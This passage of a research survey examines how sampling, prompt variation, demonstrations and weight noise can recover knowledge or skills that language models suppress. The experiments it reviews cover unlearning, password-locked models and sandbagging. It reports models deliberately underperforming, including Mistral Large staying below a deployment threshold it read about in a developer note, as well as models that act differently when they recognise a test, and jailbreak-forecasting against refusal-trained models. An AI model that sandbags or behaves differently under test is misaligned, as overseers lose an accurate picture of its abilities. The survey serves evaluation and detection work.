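| Llama-3.1 8B | 39.4 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 27.7 | 17.7 | 21.8 | 44.6 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 60.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 73.6 |

A high temperature did help on a much simpler task. Llama had to find the best of five buttons, where the best one paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. At a temperature of 0.7, it pressed the best button in only 10% of its 500 turns, because it usually settled on another one early. At 1.5, it pressed the best button 67.5% of the time, close to DORA's 70.3%. Choosing a button takes very few words, so randomness is unlikely to garble the answer. In the cooking games, higher temperatures produced more invalid or incoherent commands.

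DORA's scoring step also limits what it can surface. When Gurjar and colleagues chose at random from the same lists, the agent did worse than with ordinary prompting, so the preference for likely actions is important to the method. But a suppressed action is by definition unlikely. It would have to appear in the model's list and then be chosen over actions that score higher.

### Rewarding different content

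Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, build a preference for different content into the training reward. They represent each answer by a vector h, the average of the model's internal activations over the answer, and measure its novelty as

b = hᵀ M⁻¹ h, where M = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

The sum runs over all the answers in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. An answer gets a high value if few others share its vector's direction. In a simplified group of eight vectors of length 1, where seven point the same way and the eighth is at a right angle to them, the seven would each score about 0.14 and the eighth about 1. Training adds β times this value to the ordinary reward.

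With this formula, GRPO would get a signal even from a group of eight wrong answers, since their rewards would no longer be equal. But the signal would favour the most unusual failure, which may be no closer to a correct answer. The bonus compares an answer only with others in its group, so it doesn't reward a method for being new to the training run as a whole.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with this bonus and tested it on AIME 2024. It solved as many problems within 80 samples as a model trained with ordinary GRPO did within 256. On this benchmark and two others, its pass@k at large k matched or exceeded the original model's, while the GRPO model's was lower than the original's. Its answers were also less likely under the original model than the GRPO model's answers were, which suggests that the bonus did more than increase the frequency of solutions the original model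 was already most likely to produce.

The novelty measure can give nonsense a high score. In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues used it to pick a varied subset from a large pool of answers. In four of five sampling settings, this took fewer checks than random picking to find correct answers. The exception was a temperature of 1.5, where they suspect incoherent answers looked novel. The measure also helped weak models less than strong ones, and sometimes made the weak models' results worse.

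### Models that withhold a skill

None of these experiments with temperature, entropy bonuses or novelty rewards used a model that withholds a skill. Their gains are evidence about the ordinary narrowing of outputs during training and about exploration in models that were not withholding skills. A model that withholds a skill could get an entropy bonus by rewording its failed answers, or a novelty bonus by failing in different ways.

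The closest evidence comes from Jang and colleagues, who trained copies of Qwen3-14B to do badly on a multiple-choice biology test and then used GRPO to try to recover the skill. One copy learned to give any wrong answer, and its accuracy rose from 25% to over 50% under GRPO. Another learned to choose the shortest option, and its accuracy stayed flat, even though it followed its rule only about 80% of the time, while the first copy followed its own 95% of the time. A fixed rule makes the rollouts in a group more likely to earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO with less to learn from. Larger groups generally sped up recovery but did not help the second copy recover.

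Jang and colleagues list temperature, top-p and entropy bonuses as the usual ways to encourage exploration, but they evaluate monitoring, adding noise to the weights and supervised fine-tuning as countermeasures. A higher temperature might make the second copy break its rule more often, but whether that would be enough to recover the skill is untested.

They also compared the wording of a model's programs before and after training it to withhold its coding skill. After the training, the programs used more varied pairs of neighbouring words and overlapped less with one another. A developer checking the variety of the model's output would therefore have seen no sign that it was withholding anything.

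## What varying the prompt adds to varying the sampling

Temperature, cutoffs and entropy bonuses all act on the probabilities that a model computes for a given prompt. Changing the prompt makes the model compute different probabilities. This can bring out a behaviour that no practical temperature would, provided the developer finds a prompt that makes the behaviour likely.

### How a new prompt can shift a whole answer

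Temperature doesn't change how a model ranks the possible next tokens, but a new prompt can, because the model scores them based on all the preceding text, including the prompt. The prompt stays in context for the whole answer, so at every step it can raise the scores of all the tokens a behaviour requires without making nonsense more likely.

In the earlier worked example, a behaviour requires three withheld tokens, each with a score of −10 compared with 0 for the favourite. It appears about once in 11 trillion answers at T = 1, and once in 130 billion at T = 1.2. Suppose a new prompt raises each withheld token's score to −2. The behaviour then appears about once in 600 answers at T = 1, with hardly any change in the amount of junk.

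Even a meaningless addition to the prompt can reorder the tokens. A language model reads each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), researchers appended 20 vectors of random numbers to the prompt, with the same overall mean and variance as the vectors of real tokens. They drew new vectors for every answer and tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-500. The table compares the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer with those at T = 1 and no added vectors:

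| Setting | Rank correlation with the original order | Probability outside the original top ten | Accuracy of the full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 2 | 1.00 | 5.2% | 20.8% |
| Temperature of 3 | 1.00 | 29.1% | 1.4% |
| Random vectors, temperature of 1 | 0.71 | 21.9% | 73.3% |

The accuracy column understates how well temperature can do, because the higher temperature applied to every token in the answer, not just the first. A temperature that starts high and then falls is a fairer comparison, but it didn't close the gap in the share of problems solved within 16 attempts.

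On AIME 2024, the model solved 6 of the 30 problems within 16 attempts at T = 1. It solved 9 when all 16 attempts shared one set of random vectors, and 11 when each attempt had its own. Variety between attempts therefore accounts for only two of the five extra problems, and both counts are small.

The effect of the random vectors fades as the answer grows. With L random vectors and n ordinary tokens in the context, the share of a model's attention that goes to the random vectors is

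w = L / (L + n × e^g)

where g measures how much more strongly the attention favours ordinary tokens. If g is zero, 20 random vectors get 17% of the attention next to 100 ordinary tokens, but only 2% next to 1,000. Most of the disturbance therefore falls on the opening, which is where the Countdown experiments located most of the narrowing. A change in the wording of the question need not fade like this, since the researchers found that attention to the question stayed fairly even throughout the answer.

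### One useful prompt in a thousand

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 versions of a request. The model shows the behaviour 30% of the time on one version and never on the other 999, so the average rate is 0.03%. But a group of 16 rollouts on the one useful prompt has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁶) of containing at least one success. On average it contains about five successes and eleven failures, so GRPO has both to compare. The other 999 groups contain only failures and give no signal.

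If every prompt had a rate of 0.03% instead, the same 16,000 rollouts would also contain about five successes on average, scattered over several groups, so concentrating the behaviour in one prompt doesn't by itself produce more successes. Both cases improve on the original prompt, where the rate might be one in a billion and 16,000 rollouts would almost certainly contain no successes. Concentration helps afterwards, because a developer who has found the useful prompt can keep sampling from it and get a success in roughly a third of rollouts.

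When useful prompts are rare, trying many prompts is also more likely to find a success than sampling fewer prompts repeatedly. If one in 1,000 prompts in a very large pool is useful, a random draw of 1,000 includes at least one useful prompt only 63% of the time, and extra rollouts don't help if the draw has none. Running 16,000 different prompts once each takes the same number of rollouts as running 1,000 prompts 16 times each, and finds a success 99% of the time. GRPO needs several rollouts per prompt, so a developer would do better to search widely first and then train on what the search finds.

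Varying the prompt helps only if the set contains a prompt that lifts the suppression. If each of a thousand prompts produces the behaviour in one sample per billion, the average rate is still one in a billion. Paraphrases may well all have rates that low if a model withholds everything on a topic, however the request is worded. With a password-locked model, the prompt that lifts the suppression contains a string that no paraphrase would include by accident.

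### Experiments that compare prompts with temperature

Hsu, Khattab and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Grounding by Trying*. They trained models to write search queries for questions whose answers are spread over several Wikipedia articles. Each query's reward depended on how many relevant articles it found and how high they ranked. To get varied queries, they put different sets of worked examples into the prompt, each built separately by an automatic optimiser. They used four sets for the HotpotQA benchmark.

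The table shows how often the queries sampled for a HotpotQA question included at least one with the maximum reward. The last column shows the percentage of relevant articles that Llama 3 8B found within two searches after training on these queries. Before training, it found 54.7%.

| Examples in the prompt | Temperature | Questions with a top-scoring query | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
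| None | 0.7 | 43.9% | – |
| None | 1.35 | 46.3% | – |
| None | 2.0 | 41.0% | 69.9% |
| One fixed set | 2.0 | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Several sets | 2.0 | 47.5% | 73.7% |
| Several sets | 0.7 | 54.2% | 78.1% |

Without examples, a higher temperature helped up to a point and then hurt. Varied examples at an ordinary temperature of 0.7 did better than any temperature alone. But the experiment didn't include a fixed set of examples at 0.7, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from variety and how much from having good examples at all. At a temperature of 2.0, several sets of examples were no better than one set at producing a top-scoring query, though they did lead to better training. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, the differences were small. With varied examples at 0.7, 13.8% of the questions had a top-scoring query, compared with 12.6% with no examples at the same temperature.

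The optimiser built the examples from the model's own attempts, which helps only if some of those attempts succeed. For a behaviour the model almost never shows, the developer would have to write the examples or take them from another model.

A more recent study measures how high the temperature would have to go. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the scores of the two most likely tokens were more than 14 apart. To turn a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split, the temperature would have to be

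T = 14 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 17

OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At that setting, the second token would come up about once in 1,100 calls.

Jang, Kim and Lee then tested a remedy: picking one of 36 prompt versions at random for each call. The versions differ in the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description of the person. GPT-4o answered 100 opinion-poll questions in the role of 100 different people. With a fixed prompt, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the person-question pairs that they repeated 50 times. Varying the prompt reduced the distance between the model's answers and the real poll results from 0.46 to 0.36, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Changing the temperature and top-p reduced it by less than a fifth as much.

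Trivial changes to the prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, achieved only 13% of the improvement in one test and none in another. A developer who makes only such changes may therefore produce thousands of prompts that the model responds to as if they were the same prompt.

However, the study doesn't show that spread from prompts always helps more than the same amount of spread from temperature. Temperature did worse mainly because it spread the answers less. A temperature of 1.5 increased their entropy by only 0.07 nats, compared with 0.42 for the varied prompts, but the improvement per nat was similar (0.21 and 0.27). On Countdown, Zhou and Li tried only one changed prompt, a request for another method, and it had no clear advantage over a higher temperature.

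When the researchers asked the same model to describe the distribution instead of sampling from it, it came within 0.03 of the target on average. Six attempts to correct its sampling through prompts, including naming its bias and showing it examples, left the distance at 0.43 or more. Describing a distribution is a different task from sampling, so this goes beyond prompt variation, but it does show that a model can have knowledge that one form of request never brings out. Jang, Kim and Lee caution that their varied prompts can only shift probability among options the model already considers.

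### Letting the model write part of its own prompt

A developer can combine both methods by having the model write a short plan at a high temperature, then an answer based on that plan at a lower one. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), the plan is called an intent and can be a few keywords or a one-line summary. The intent becomes part of the context for the answer, so it works like an addition to the prompt.

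In the worked example with the withheld token at −10, the best single temperature produced the behaviour about once in 7,400 answers. Suppose the withheld token begins a six-token intent, and the model carries out whatever the intent states. Sampling the intent at T = 1.5 and the answer at T = 1 produces the behaviour about once in 2,000 answers, and only the six intent tokens have the higher risk of being junk.

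The researchers tested the method on 182 recent programming problems with Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. The model wrote its intents as comments, one for every one to three lines of code. They tuned the temperatures for both methods on separate problems:

| Method | Problems solved with one attempt | Within five | Within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, temperature of 0.52 | 34 | 45 | 48 |
| Intents at 0.73, code at 0.60 | 30 | 50 | 55 |

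The method solved four fewer problems with one attempt and seven more with ten. That fits the expected trade of reliability for variety, but a difference of seven problems out of 182 is weak evidence. The two tuned temperatures were also close together and well below 1, far from the settings that would surface a very unlikely intent.

Another experiment set the two temperatures equal to test which part of the method matters. On programming problems, equal temperatures solved more problems within five or ten attempts than ordinary sampling, but fewer than separate temperatures. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, equal temperatures did as well as separate ones, so the gain there came from writing the intent. The intents led the models to take smaller steps, which can improve the answers without adding a new approach.

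The method assumes that the answer follows the intent, which may not hold for a model that withholds a skill. Such a model could write a sound plan and then carry it out badly, or it could avoid the relevant plans altogether. The researchers also note that on reasoning tasks the method needs a reliable way to check answers. It brought no gain in training on multiple-choice questions, where a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

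### Finding and forecasting the rare prompt

The useful prompt still has to be found, and an automated search can settle on a few prompts just as a model can settle on a few outputs. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with PPO to write prompts that make another model produce toxic text. Under ordinary training, the prompt writer kept repeating a few effective prompts. A higher temperature or an entropy bonus alone barely widened the range. Hong and colleagues then added a reward for prompts that differ from all earlier ones in wording and meaning. The prompts became much more varied and remained at least as effective. Some of them drew toxic text from a version of Llama 2 trained to avoid it.

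Their reward came from a classifier that scored each response for toxicity, so the search could improve on partial successes. If a model fails completely on every prompt but one, there are no partial successes to improve on. The novelty reward would still push the search into new areas, but the score wouldn't rise as the search got closer to the one prompt that works.

If the search finds nothing, the developer may still be able to estimate what a larger one would find. Jones and colleagues measure, for each prompt in a test set, the probability p that the model shows the behaviour. They convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and look at the ten prompts with the highest scores. For many kinds of distribution, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the top end. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.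 This amounts to assuming that the highest probability among n prompts follows

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−c)

with C and c taken from the fitted line.

For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts produces the behaviour with a probability of one in a million, and the best of 1,000 with a probability of one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in prompts reduces −ln p by a third. If this trend continues, −ln p falls to 6.1 with 10,000 prompts, or about one in 460, and to 4.1 with 100,000, or about one in 60. The developer would expect to find a fairly productive prompt among 100,000, even though trying each of the first 1,000 once would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour.

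Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed text. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the best prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The forecasts that extrapolated furthest in the whole study spanned nearly three orders of magnitude.

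The forecasts were also used to decide whether to spend a search budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of cases, and in 79% of those where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. Always choosing the option that won more often would have been right in 54% of cases.

The Claude models in these tests had learned to refuse such requests, so the method can work on some models trained to withhold a behaviour. Some prompts came closer than others to breaking the refusals, and the line fitted through the ten highest scores captured this gradual change. A model that withholds a behaviour unless it sees a particular cue wouldn't show the same gradual change. Suppose the cue occurs in one query out of 50,000 and switches the behaviour fully on. A test with 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including the cue,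 so the ten highest scores would almost always come from queries without it. A million queries in deployment would include about 20 with the cue, so the forecast could be far too low even if the line fitted well.

The extrapolation also assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied larger numbers of queries, but not different kinds of queries. A model that recognises tests and withholds the behaviour only during them would violate this assumption, even if the developer could see no difference between the two sets of prompts apart from some detail that gives the test away.

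### What prompts and temperature do during training

Once a developer trains the model, finding the behaviour is only part of the task. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) break down how reinforcement learning removes an unwanted behaviour into five steps. Applied to a model that withholds a skill, they are:

1. Opportunity: the training includes prompts on which the model would withhold the skill.
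2. Slip: on some of these prompts, the model fails to withhold it.
3. Reward change: the slip earns a different reward from the usual withholding.
4. Update: the training algorithm turns that difference into a change in the policy.
5. Generalisation: the change affects more than the prompts on which the slips occurred.

Each step depends on the one before, so the withholding persists if any step fails. Prompt variation acts mainly on the first step. Brown and colleagues give the example of a model that underperforms only if it believes the year is 2027 or later. If every training prompt implies an earlier year, the model performs normally at any temperature, and training has nothing to correct. Varying the stated year can bring out the underperformance so that training can correct it.

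Raising the temperature acts on the second step by making the model more likely to stray from its strategy. Brown and colleagues expect this to work best when the wanted and unwanted actions already have similar probabilities. The earlier arithmetic on sampling budgets leads to the same conclusion.

The division isn't strict, because a new prompt can also cause slips. Unusual wording may make the model less reliable at classifying a question as part of the topic it withholds. Brown and colleagues suggest varying prompts across rollouts when the withholding depends on exact features of the prompt, though they present this as an untested proposal. Neither method helps if slips and failures receive the same reward.

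The useful prompt in the earlier example may be one where the model doesn't withhold the skill. Rewarding its successes there strengthens the skill on that prompt but gives the model no practice on the prompts where it does withhold it, so the result depends on the fifth step.

### Whether the learning carries over to the original prompt

A developer who has collected successful answers under a changed prompt can train the model under that prompt and hope the improvement carries over to the original one. Alternatively, the developer can pair each answer with the original prompt and train the model to produce it there, which researchers call context distillation.

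Context distillation is supervised training, so it does not need the correction that on-policy training needs at a higher temperature. If a changed prompt raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 30%, an exact correction would give that answer a weight of about one in 300,000, which cancels the advantage of having found it.

Distillation works fairly well for models that aren't withholding anything. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B's queries retrieved 54.7% of the relevant articles with an ordinary prompt and 64.8% with the best set of examples. After distillation, they retrieved 69.8% without examples, and further training on pairs of better and worse queries raised this to 77.1%.

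*From Noise to Diversity* also reports a test of this kind, on 32,737 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved at most once in four attempts. In eight new attempts at each problem, the model solved 23.8% of them at least once with the ordinary prompt and 49.7% with random vectors added. The selection favours the random vectors because it picked problems on which the ordinary prompt does badly, but a developer looking for a missing behaviour also starts with cases where the ordinary prompt does badly.

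They then fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions and tested it without any random vectors. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 43.8%, compared with 42.1% for a copy trained on solutions found with the ordinary prompt. Some of the learning therefore carried over to testing without the vectors, but the comparison doesn't show whether the solutions were better or just more numerous, since the random vectors yielded about three times as many correct answers.

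Carry-over may fail when a model is trying to underperform. Brown, Kirch and colleagues report a test of this in a companion post. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on every subject, then trained it by reinforcement learning in debates, where two copies of the model argued over an answer and a judge scored them. In some runs, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to keep underperforming on health questions by always choosing A, and to answer all other questions normally.

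In one version, all the training questions came from subjects other than health. Without the instruction to underperform, accuracy on health questions recovered almost as much as if the model had trained on them, but with the instruction it barely rose. Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting, because improvement on one set of questions stops spreading to the other.

Skilful underperformance doesn't explain the result, because the model often revealed why it had picked a wrong answer, and the judges penalised it. When health questions made up half of each training batch, accuracy on them rose as fast as on the others. When they made up their natural share of about 14%, it rose much more slowly. The instruction therefore didn't prevent the model from learning from health questions, but it kept the model from applying to them what it learned from other questions.

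Brown and colleagues' provisional explanation for the split is that the model starts by reasoning about underperforming, which puts it in a context that the other training questions never produce. A difference in behaviour alone wasn't enough to cause the split, since the same effect didn't appear when they told the model to write a haiku before answering health questions.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about prompt variation, because it compares different topics rather than different wordings of the same question. The instruction to underperform was also still in the prompt during testing, so the model's low accuracy partly reflects obedience to that instruction. A model with the same aim trained into its weights might respond differently. Even so, a developer who trains on a prompt that lifts the suppression has reason to keep the original prompt in the training data and to measure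 progress on it.

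## Experiments on models trained to withhold knowledge or skill

Most of the models in the experiments so far were not suppressing any knowledge or skill. To test elicitation on deliberate suppression, researchers train or instruct a model to withhold something they know it has, then try to recover it. Repeated sampling works on some of these models, especially those trained to stop giving particular facts. Researchers have tested it much less on models that withhold a skill, and most have instead changed those models' weights or internal activations.

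### Forgotten answers that come back

Unlearning means training a model to stop producing chosen knowledge, such as private data or dangerous biology, while keeping the rest of its abilities. A typical method lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten and trains the model to keep giving other answers as before. Developers usually check the result with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead sampled unlearned models many times and found that seemingly forgotten answers often came back.

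One question asks what field Ji-Yeon Park, an invented author, writes about. The model was meant to forget the answer, "leadership". After unlearning, it answered "geology" when sampled once, but at least one of 128 samples gave the answer "leadership".

A forgotten answer can return because sampling one unlikely token may make the rest of the answer likely. In one example, a model had to forget that a practical driving test in Northern Ireland costs £45.50. After writing the pound sign, it gave the correct first digit an average probability of about 18%. Once it had written that digit, the next one had a probability of 64%, and the final zero had 86%. These figures average only two leaking answers, but they illustrate the easiest case for sampling, in which only one token is unlikely.

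The measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Each S is a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answer a sample reveals. If the score can only be 0 or 1, leak@k is the same as pass@k with a leak in place of a correct answer, and the same estimator applies. With graded scores, the estimate is the highest score in each possible set of k samples, averaged over all the sets. For example, if three samples score 0, 0.5 and 1, the three pairs have highest scores of 0.5, 1 and 1, so the estimate of leak@2 is about 0.83.

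The main test used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. A Llama model with one billion parameters was trained on facts about 200 of these authors and was then made to forget 20 of them, who were covered by 400 questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers to each of these questions at a temperature of 1 without a top-p cutoff. A second model judged whether each response contained the correct answer, which counted as a leak. The table shows the share of questions with at least one leak. GradDiff, NPO, LoUK, PMC and RULE are unlearning methods.

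| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 128 samples | Growth rate γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% | 0.359 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% | 0.155 |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 72.5% | 83.5% | 0.293 |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% | 0.223 |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 37.2% | 60.2% | 0.141 |
| PMC | 1.0% | 4.7% | 9.6% | 14.9% | 0.027 |
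| RULE with GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.1% | 0.006 |

The growth rate comes from a curve that the researchers fitted to each model's results:

Lₖ = 1 − (1 − L₁) × k^(−γ)

Here Lₖ is leak@k, so 1 − Lₖ is the share still hidden after k samples. Doubling k multiplies the hidden share by 2^(−γ). For NPO this factor is about 0.86, so each doubling uncovers about 14% of what was still hidden. The curve predicts a leak rate of 73% after 128 samples, close to the measured 74.5%.

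Leaks grow this slowly because some questions leak much more readily than others. If every question leaked in 20.6% of samples, 84% would have leaked within eight samples, but the measured figure was 47.6%. The first few samples expose the questions that leak readily, and the remaining questions rarely leak in further samples. The curve fits poorly for some methods that start with few leaks. For LoUK it predicts 52% after 128 samples, but the measured figure was 60%, so a developer who relied on the curve would have underestimated the risk.

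An average over samples can hide leaks on questions that seem safe. With greedy decoding, the NPO model gave the forgotten answer to 19% of the questions. With sampling, the average leak rate was almost the same, at 20.5%, but questions that had leaked under greedy decoding now leaked in 62% of samples, and those that had not leaked before now did so in 11%. A few dozen samples would very probably reveal an answer that leaks 11% of the time, so this suppression is far weaker than the kind that sampling has little chance of revealing.

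However, many of these leaks may be guesses. The model that never saw the 20 authors still answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 samples. Some of the questions are easy to guess, such as which genre an author writes in. Only the excess over 62% is therefore evidence that knowledge survived unlearning, and it is 12 percentage points for NPO and 21 for GradDiff. LoUK scored slightly lower than the model that never saw the authors, so its leaks are not evidence of surviving knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget is too strong for this benchmark.

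### Training against the sampled leaks

RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, left almost no leaks on TOFU because it trains against answers that the model samples. In each round, the current model generates several answers to every question. The method scores them, adds the leaking ones to the list of texts to forget, and trains on the longer list. Ordinary unlearning uses a fixed list, usually with one wording per answer, so it may leave other wordings of the same fact almost untouched.

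Like on-policy reinforcement learning, RULE can act only on what the model samples. It can keep lowering the probability of the leaks it finds until they no longer appear in the training samples, and a tester who draws a similar number of samples will then seldom find them either. PMC, the other method with few leaks, also trains on the model's own samples. However, it reduced the score on questions about the other authors from 0.369 to 0.235, while RULE's score was 0.397.

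A model that had never learned about the authors would be expected to guess the answers to about 62% of the questions within 128 samples, but the RULE model answered only 4% correctly. Its training must have taught it to avoid correct answers, or to answer in a way that rarely matches them. The facts might still be stored in the weights, but sampling can't establish whether they are.

RULE did less well on MUSE-News, a set of questions about news articles. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model was scored on how many words of the forgotten answer it reproduced within 128 samples, and it scored 0.68 with RULE and 0.94 with NPO alone. With RULE, its score on the questions it was meant to keep answering fell from 0.32 before unlearning to 0.20. The paper also reports 25 repeated TOFU runs labelled as RULE, with an average leak rate of 83% after 128 samples. Those figures almost exactly match the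 ones for plain GradDiff, so the label is probably a mistake.

A model can also stop leaking because unlearning damaged it. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, a model unlearned with NPO scored 26% at every number of samples, about what a single guess per question would score with four options. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when they asked it to answer freely, it wrote gibberish. The absence of leaks in such a model is weak evidence about whether the knowledge could be recovered by repairing it.

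### Password-locked models

Unlearning research mostly concerns facts. To study hidden skills, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). The researchers could use the password to see how well each model could do, then measure how much of the hidden skill they recovered without the password.

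Their definitions help distinguish a hidden capability from a missing one. A model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying it. A prompt that asks for a professional translation from French meets this condition, but one that includes a French dictionary does not. The capability is hidden from a developer who doesn't know any prompt that brings it out.

The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. When explaining mistakes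 in code, the models improved quickly but stayed well below their performance with the password.

Demonstrations can work even if the model almost never samples the behaviour. Supervised training raises the score of a demonstrated token v at a rate proportional to

1 − p(v)

which is nearly 1 when the token's probability is one in a million. On-policy reinforcement learning would give such a token a direct push only about once in a million tries.

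The quality of the demonstrations matters, though. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama but didn't reach their full performance, regardless of the number of examples. This is a serious limit for tests of dangerous skills, because nobody may be able to write demonstrations that match the model's hidden ability.

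Training on a few good answers also unlocked skills that the answers didn't demonstrate. Models trained on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics recovered their performance in the others. Demonstrations in mathematics could also unlock programming in a model locked on both, often even when each subject had its own password. On multiple-choice questions, how much carried over depended on the subject. The researchers suggest that being right in general may be easier for a model to represent than being right about biology alone.

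Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to recognise good answers, but it was less reliable. In expert iteration, the locked model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, 32,000 in all, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 from each round. Expert iteration and a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. Both did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that seldom solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to train on. When a model was locked to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning had no good answers to train on.

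These results fit the expectation that reinforcement learning needs successes frequent enough to appear within the sampling budget. The password-locked models were trained to imitate a weaker model, so when locked they succeeded about as often as that model did. In programming, this was often enough for training to start. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations and then applying reinforcement learning often worked better and took fewer steps. The demonstrations could be well below the hidden skill, as long as they made some successes likely enough to sample.

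Later work found a similar difference between the two approaches. Jang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed to restore some withheld skills, but supervised training on correct examples did restore them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that prompting was unreliable, while training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance.

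### Noise in the weights

A developer who has neither good demonstrations nor enough successes to reward can disturb the model itself. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added a small random number to each of the weights they altered, with a standard deviation σ:

new weight = old weight + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²)

Adding noise to a model that is already performing at its full ability should only make it perform worse. If the model is deliberately underperforming, the noise may disrupt the cause of the underperformance before it damages the skill. In that case, accuracy rises as the noise increases, then falls once the noise is too strong.

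The researchers tried about 100 noise levels up to 0.01, with five random draws, and divided the best accuracy by the accuracy without noise. They tested each model with a prompt telling it to underperform and with an ordinary prompt. They report a significant gain in all 17 pairings of an underperforming model with a benchmark, although their table lists 18. Mistral-7B, for example, reached 2.5 times its original score on WMDP when told to underperform, compared with 1.05 times when told to do well.

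Two further tests used password-locked models. The best noise setting multiplied one model's score on school mathematics by 5.0 and the other's score on WMDP by 3.1. When the prompt included the password, noise produced practically no gain in either model.

Some of these gains may come from better guessing rather than recovered skill. A model that deliberately picks wrong answers can score far below the 25% expected from random choice on four-option questions. The largest gain in the table, a factor of 10.3 for Phi-3-medium on a science test, could be a rise from 9% to 93% or from 2.4% to 25%. In the second case, the noise would only have made the model answer at random. The results on school mathematics are more convincing because those questions have no options to guess from.

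Taking the best result from about 500 noisy copies also inflates the gains somewhat. Models with ordinary prompts improved too, by up to 14%, but most of the gains in the underperforming models were much larger. A simple classifier told the two groups apart by the size of the gain, with an average accuracy of 96% on models it had not seen.

Mistral Large underperformed without being instructed to. In the test, it had to open files to find the evaluation script, and these files included a developer's note that a model that did too well on the mathematics questions would not be deployed. The model answered 20 of 30 problems correctly, and in its written reasoning on failed problems it mentioned staying below the threshold. Two noisy copies answered all 30 correctly and never mentioned the note in their reasoning. This is a single small test, but it comes closer to strategic underperformance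 than a password-locked model does.

### One lasting disturbance or a new one at every token

Weight noise and temperature both introduce randomness. Temperature sampling makes a new random choice at every token, but it doesn't change the order of the token probabilities. Weight noise randomly changes the weights once, and they stay changed for the whole answer. This can change which token is most likely, so the hidden skill can appear even with greedy decoding.

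The difference matters most if a model can withhold a skill at several points. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a program requires the model to choose the serious option at five points, and that at a raised temperature it does so 10% of the time at each. It would choose the serious option all five times in one answer out of 100,000. Now suppose that one noisy copy in ten has lost the tendency to withhold but kept the skill. A developer who tries 30 copies has a 96% chance of including at least one such copy, which can produce the whole program repeatedly.

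Raising the temperature also leaves intact whatever makes the model withhold, so the model can go back to underperforming after an unlikely token. If noise added to the weights breaks that mechanism, the model can no longer do this. But the noise affects every skill at once, and Tice and colleagues expect weaker results on harder tasks, where the skill itself may be fragile.

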